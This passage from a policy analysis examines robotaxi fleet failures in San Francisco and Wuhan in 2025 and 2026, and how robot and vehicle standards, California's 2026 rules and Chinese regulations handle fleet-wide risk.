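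An operator can also limit how many cars enter a district. The right limit depends on how many cars could get stuck at once and how fast crews can remove them. Suppose crews can clear ten cars an hour and the city will accept two hours of obstruction, which allows 20 stuck cars. In the San Francisco blackout, crews and others had to retrieve at least 63 cars, about 8% of the 829 in the affected area. If the same share got stuck, the limit would be about 260 cars. If a lost network connection could strand every car, the limit would be 20.

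Limits like these are most disruptive when demand for rides is highest. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes the jam near the Presidio and Crissy Field in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when thousands of people were presumably trying to get home. A limit would have meant fewer cars to tow but more people without transport.

Operators could wait to lower the limit until trouble begins. The electricity company's account in Smart Cities Dive puts the peak of the December 2025 outage at about 3 pm, two hours before requests from Waymo's cars surged. Under a rule based on the number of dark traffic signals, Waymo could have started withdrawing cars before the queue grew. It would also have withdrawn cars during some outages they could have handled.

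When the network fails, cars need to be able to get out of the way on their own. They could store a map of safe places to stop, keep some battery charge in reserve and give police a simple way to move them. If the pull-over function is part of the main driving software, a fault in that software can disable both driving and pulling over, so a separate, simpler program would be more independent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a backup system that only brings a car to a safe stop might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by established methods. Finding a gap at the kerb in heavy traffic is harder, and Bishop and colleagues doubt that simple monitors can deal with every dangerous situation on public roads.

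A human driver in each car can move it without a network. Smart Cities Dive quotes Elon Musk's claim that the blackout did not affect Tesla's robotaxis in San Francisco, which had human drivers on board. Putting a driver in every car would defeat the purpose of a driverless fleet, but it would be cheaper to have a few trained people in each district who can reach a stopped car and drive it away.

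### What operators have changed since December 2025

Waymo has made the most public changes. Besides the update that lets its cars cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help, it promised better emergency procedures and updated training for police and firefighters, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The company also seems to have started reducing its fleet before expected disruptions. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo tracked an approaching storm, cut the number of cars, then paused the service at about 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere. This outcome was far better than the one in the blackout, but the storm did not cut off power to a third of the city, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the new measures would cope with another outage.

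An earlier fix for flooding was also incomplete. Rivers mentions a flood-related recall earlier in 2026, but cars were still getting stuck in floodwater in November. By contrast, withdrawing the cars from freeways certainly prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it means giving up all freeway service.

Baidu had not explained by early September what it changed after the Wuhan stoppage, so outsiders can't judge whether its cars would now clear the road without a connection. Waymo has been more open, though not consistently. Axios reports that at a conference of California's regulator in January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. But a company filing that month contained detailed figures for the blackout.

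No published test compares a fleet with these measures to one without them, and large blackouts are too rare to show quickly whether the measures work. Smaller power cuts are more common and could provide evidence sooner. If Waymo published how many cars were in each affected area and how long they stopped, as it partly did for December 2025, outsiders could see whether the stops were getting rarer and shorter.

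## How standards and regulators treat a fleet

Staged updates, partitions and spare remote staff are mostly voluntary. Most safety standards and vehicle rules apply to one machine or one design, with the same requirements whether the maker builds ten copies or 20,000. California and some Chinese authorities went further in 2026, after the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, but their rules don't limit how many vehicles may fail at once.

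### Robot and vehicle standards

Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, covers the robot as sold, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, which may contain several robots. The installer must assess the hazards of the whole installation. That would include the risk of two arms trapping a worker between them. The standard covers interaction between robots only within one installation. If a bad update stopped the same model of robot in 50 factories, the standard would treat each factory as a separate case.

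ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and the zones they drive in, and the American R15.08 series has a part on installing a mobile robot or a fleet at a particular site. An installer checking a site for hazards could find that a row of stopped robots would block a fire exit, but neither standard sets a numerical limit on how many robots may stop together.

In 2025, ISO began work on a standard (ISO 25785-1) for robots that must balance to stay upright, such as humanoids. Cutting the power makes most robots safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. This is mainly a single-robot hazard, but a network fault that made every humanoid in a warehouse cut its power would make them all fall at once.

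*AERoS* (2023), a procedure for assuring robot swarms, argues that the ISO standards for industrial and service robots deal with robots individually and do not cover the safety of the swarm as a whole. The scope of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, still does not extend beyond a single robot cell.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, requires an analysis of dependent failures. Failures are dependent when the probability that they occur together differs from the product of their separate probabilities, as in common-cause failures and cascades. The analysis covers dependence between parts of one vehicle, such as two brake controllers that share a power supply, but not between two cars that share a software fault.

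The standard's hazard ranking has the same limit. Engineers rate how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. None of these ratings goes up when 4,000 cars have the same fault. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 also sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Four thousand cars running day and night would take about three years to reach that many hours, which is a comfortable margin if failures are independent. The standard sets no such target for software faults, which are the most likely to reach every car. It controls them through the development process instead.

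UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the product is acceptably safe. A developer could list a whole fleet stopping at once as a hazard, and an assessor could object if it were missing. This makes UL 4600 the easiest of these standards to extend to fleets, but it sets no pass/fail limit, so the developer would have to propose and defend one.

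### UN rules and US recalls

Two UN regulations from 2021 cover the channels through which one fault or attack can reach many cars. Regulation 155 requires makers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, and its list of threats includes attacks through the maker's servers. Regulation 156 requires makers to track which vehicles receive which update. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state. That would help with a corrupted file, but not with an update that installs correctly and causes cars to pass stopped school buses. Neither regulation requires a staged rollout or limits how many vehicles may receive an update on the same day.

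The UN also has rules for automated driving itself. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, approved in June 2026, is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Approval covers a driving system and the type of vehicle that carries it, regardless of how many are on the road. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that China, the United States, the EU and four other countries asked in November for permission to start work on amendments. The proposed timetable runs to January 2029, so a fleet-level requirement in these rules is probably years away.

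As of May 2026, the United States had no federal law on driverless-car safety, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). A bill in the House of Representatives was still a draft, and earlier versions had failed in 2017 and 2021. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the main federal remedy is the recall.

A recall works at the fleet level in one sense, since it covers every vehicle with the defect. But it starts only after somebody finds a defect in the vehicle or its equipment, and a shortage of remote staff or an unanswered hotline doesn't obviously qualify. NHTSA's standing order on crash reports has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without crashing.

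### California's 2026 regulations

Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules give a regulator clearer power over fleet size than any other instrument discussed here. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the DMV to order a company to reduce its daily fleet in an area the department chooses. The department can also restrict where and when the vehicles operate, on which types of road and in what weather, or require a person in each vehicle. A restriction can take effect immediately if the department finds an imminent hazard. The company can have it lifted by showing that it has dealt with the problem.

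The DMV used its imminent-hazard power to restrict road types when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. Its power to restrict fleet size is just as flexible, but it comes with no threshold or method for choosing the size, and no equivalent of the limits on societal risk that British regulators apply to industrial sites. The department would probably use it only after something had gone wrong.

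A company has to apply for approval before it adds new areas, road types, vehicle models or operating hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It doesn't have to apply just to add cars or new driving software. It has to tell local authorities which roads it will use and when, but not how many cars it will send.

The required testing doesn't depend on fleet size either. A maker of ordinary-sized cars needs 50,000 autonomous test miles for a first permit. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers that distance in an hour and a half. By the rule of three, even 50,000 miles without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 per 100,000 miles, or 48 failures a day in that fleet. The California DMV also reviews a description of the company's safety case. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard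 exists for automated driving, and leaves companies to explain which standards they followed.

#### Emergencies and remote staff

Since 1 July 2026, robotaxi companies have had to certify that remote staff answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. The staff must know the car's situation and be able to stop it, make it move or let someone at the scene move it. The rule addresses a failure seen during the San Francisco blackout, when one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. It lets each company decide how many staff to have, which suits a fleet whose needs change. But a company can meet the 30-second limit every ordinary day and still have far too few staff for a blackout.

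Emergency officials can also send a message that marks an area as off limits. The company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid it. This is a fleet-level requirement because it applies to all the company's cars at once. However, the cars don't have to be gone within two minutes, and the instruction can't reach a car that has lost its connection. Companies have to use a redundant communications network and describe what happens if the link fails. The phone and evacuation rules cover only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which leaves out the heavy trucks that the same regulations now allow on California's roads.

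One requirement bars makers from letting a privately owned car drive itself until the car has installed the updates they have validated and released. This gets safety fixes to owners who would otherwise postpone them, but it also puts every car on the same software version. To stage a rollout, a maker would presumably have to release the update to one group of cars at a time.

#### What the DMV will be able to see

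Companies now report immobilised driverless vehicles every quarter. For commercial fleets, the reports include times and places, so the DMV could see whether 50 cars stopped on 50 different days or all on one evening. Companies also report the miles each car drives, which lets the DMV calculate the rate of immobilisations per mile.

The definition may leave out much of what happened in the blackout. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the definition depends on "manual intervention", which includes a human driving the car or, if the car has no controls, a remote driver helping it. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on might not count. Nearly all the long stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on.

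Quarterly reports are also too slow for a fault that sends seven cars into a construction zone in one day. In urgent cases, the DMV can demand information about every incident of the same type, including the software version. An investigator would need this information to distinguish a shared fault from coincidence, but someone has to suspect a shared fault before the DMV will know to request it.

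### China's permit freeze and new standard

After the Wuhan stoppage, China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities. Three national agencies also told cities with robotaxis to fully review their own operations and monitor safety more closely. Baidu competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

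The freeze limited the number of vehicles across a whole country, which none of the standards above does. It kept the largest possible failure from growing but didn't shrink it, because if a company had 500 cars in one city, all 500 could still fail at once. It also held back companies that didn't run Baidu's software, which was reasonable while nobody knew the cause, since their cars might have depended on a network link in the same way. Regulators have also frozen approvals for reasons other than safety. The Star reports that they paused them in late 2024 to calm Wuhan residents who feared for taxi drivers' jobs.

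On 23 July, San Vicente reported that robotaxi authorisations were in force again. Two weeks earlier, 凤凰网 had found that most of Baidu's cars in Wuhan were still parked under covers in out-of-the-way car parks.

#### A rule for one car that helps the fleet

On 30 July 2026, China approved the draft standard that would require cars to cope with a lost connection. It was issued as GB 44721-2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is mandatory for passenger and goods vehicles with level 4 automation or level 3, in which a person must be ready to take over. The industry ministry's announcement, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), describes an assessment of the company, an inspection of its safety file, and confirmatory tests by outside laboratories on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver.

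Sun Hang, a drafter of the Chinese standard, told Xinhua that a level 4 car's minimal-risk response should aim to stop it in a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic (*自动驾驶有了安全准入基线*, 2026). California uses softer wording and asks for a description of how the car will move away from traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". According to 凤凰网, the June draft's rule on lost connections also covered failed remote help. The ministry's summary of the final version mentions the rules on minimal-risk responses but not lost connections.

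These requirements apply to one car, yet they deal directly with what apparently went wrong in Wuhan. If every car can leave the road by itself, passengers lose their ride when a server fails, but the ring road isn't blocked. A tester can check this with one car by cutting its connection. Although one car will usually find a safe place to stop, there may not be room for 100 on the same elevated road, and this test can't show whether there is.

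#### Local limits on staffing

Some Chinese cities regulate remote staff much more strictly than California does. Shanghai's measures for testing and demonstration, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per vehicle or, with approval, one for up to three vehicles. The southern city of Jiangmen requires at least one for every three vehicles, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each remote assistance agent on duty in February 2026, although its agents answer questions and don't supervise each car continuously.

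One staff member for every three cars would give the 500 cars in the earlier queue example 167 staff, enough to prevent the backlog even if each request took two minutes instead of one. But most of the staff would be idle on an ordinary day, and they couldn't help cars that had lost their connection.

Shanghai also requires companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. The rule applies to each vehicle separately, but the number of crews a company needs depends on how many vehicles fail together. Two crews could be enough if cars always broke down one at a time, but a company might need dozens if 100 stopped at once. The requirement discourages companies from running more cars than they can rescue, provided that the city enforces it even during mass breakdowns.

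### Assurance methods for swarms

Swarm researchers have tried to write fleet-level requirements from the start. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions for engineers to answer before they release a swarm. The first four cover ethics, law, whether investigators could analyse a failure, and whether users can intervene. The other six form three pairs, on physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, with one question in each pair about a single robot and one about the swarm.

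Hunt and Hauert's example is a swarm of 100 small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. To avoid physical harm, each robot must be too big for a seabird to swallow and too small to damage a boat. The swarm could still damage boats if all the robots collected in one place, so the designers would add a rule against crowding. For security, an attacker might hack one robot, or fool the swarm with a fake pollutant without hacking any of them. Hunt and Hauert also briefly apply their list of questions to warehouses, where one risk they identify for the swarm is that robots block exit routes. Asking about the single robot and the swarm separately makes the swarm harder to overlook, but the list sets no limits and depends on engineers to think of the risks.

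*AERoS* sets limits through a six-stage process: define the scope, write safety requirements, specify the test data, design the behaviour, verify it, and deploy it. At each stage, engineers add evidence to a safety case for the whole swarm. The paper's example is a public cloakroom where robots store and fetch jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Some of the cloakroom's requirements apply to the swarm as a whole, and others apply to each robot, such as a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest.

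| What the limit covers | Normal operation | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact collisions per day, all robots together | 1 | 2 |
| Share of robots standing still outside the delivery area | 10% | 20% |
| Times any robot comes within 2 metres of a person, per 1,000 seconds | 10 | 20 |
| Robots asking a trained worker for help at the same time | 5 | – |

The limits apply to the whole swarm, so each robot's share shrinks as the swarm grows. In a swarm of 10, each robot may come close to a person once every 1,000 seconds on average. In a swarm of 100, each may do so only once every 10,000 seconds. In the blackout queue example, 375 of 500 cars (75%) were standing still, which would be far over the 10% limit. Designers would also have to decide what a sixth robot does when five others are already asking for help and it isn't allowed to ask.

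Some requirements assume that many robots have faults at the same time. One demanding requirement is that the number of stationary robots must rise by no more than 10% when half the swarm has lost half its wheel motors. The communication requirements are weaker because they assume that only 10% of the robots lose contact, while a network failure could cut off all of them.

*AERoS* used a safety engineer's review and a simulation to check nearly all the requirements. The simulated room copied a laboratory measuring four metres by four. At the highest density the requirements cover, four boxes or robots per square metre, that room holds 64 objects, so it can't show how a cloakroom for 10,000 guests would behave. The paper leaves a worked example of the whole procedure to future work. Hunt and Hauert call their exercise theoretical, and neither paper reports any use outside research.

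### The dispute over fleet-level approval

The argument for fleet-level approval or reporting starts from harms that crash rates leave out. Gioino reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency chief, complained in March 2026 that police and firefighters had to move stalled robotaxis and were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Each car might be safe enough to license even if the fleet as a whole placed too much demand on the city's crews. Matthew Wansley has proposed simulating citywide emergencies, which would be one kind of fleet-level test if a regulator allowed fleets to grow only after passing it.

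The case for relying on per-vehicle records and recalls is that they already count the largest harm, injury in ordinary traffic. Tony Han, the head of WeRide, expects automated vehicles to be ten times safer than humans within a decade, though never perfectly safe. On that view, limits on growth lead to more deaths. Waymo's reported rates imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have. If a 90-day freeze kept 1,000 such cars off the road and people drove each car's 200 miles a day instead, there would be about 56 more injury crashes. More reporting isn't always useful. California stopped collecting every instance in which a test driver switched off the automated system, because the DMV found that the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety.

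The four main robotaxi cases in 2025 and 2026 support different sides.

| Case | Test of one car | Recall | Fleet-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Could have found the fault with enough bus encounters | Came after the fix | Incident reports might have shown the pattern sooner |
| Closed freeway lanes | Could have found it with enough road layouts | The first one didn't end the problem | The state's order took the cars off its freeways |
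| San Francisco blackout | Would probably have missed it | Poor fit for a shortage of staff | A limit on cars or a test of staffing could have helped |
| Wuhan stoppage | Could have found it by cutting the connection | Only afterwards | A limit on cars would have reduced the number stranded |

The Wuhan incident is the strongest argument for better per-vehicle rules. Many cars failed together, but apparently because each one depended on a connection and stopped in the road without it. Fleet-level rules find their strongest support in the San Francisco blackout, because no per-vehicle record could show how long a car would wait for an answer when hundreds of cars sent requests at once. The two-minute evacuation rule and the 30-second phone line might have shortened the delays to emergency crews, but they would not have cleared the queue of requests.

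The school-bus fault is a poor argument for state approval of every software release. Regulators would have had to catch a fault that Waymo's own testing missed, and approval would delay fixes. Under California's permit procedure, the DMV has 30 business days (six weeks) to decide whether an application is complete and another 30 to send back corrections. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in 13 days. For a fault that causes one failure per 10,000 car-days, each six-week wait would add about 17 failures in a fleet of 4,000.

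Requiring approval for growth would not delay fixes in this way, because companies plan growth many months ahead. California could add fleet size to the list of changes that need an application. For example, a company could have to apply whenever its fleet in a city doubles, and show that its remote staff, hotline and tow crews can handle a blackout at the new size. Under the current list, Waymo can go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 without applying for the increase itself, as long as the extra cars in California are approved models in approved places.
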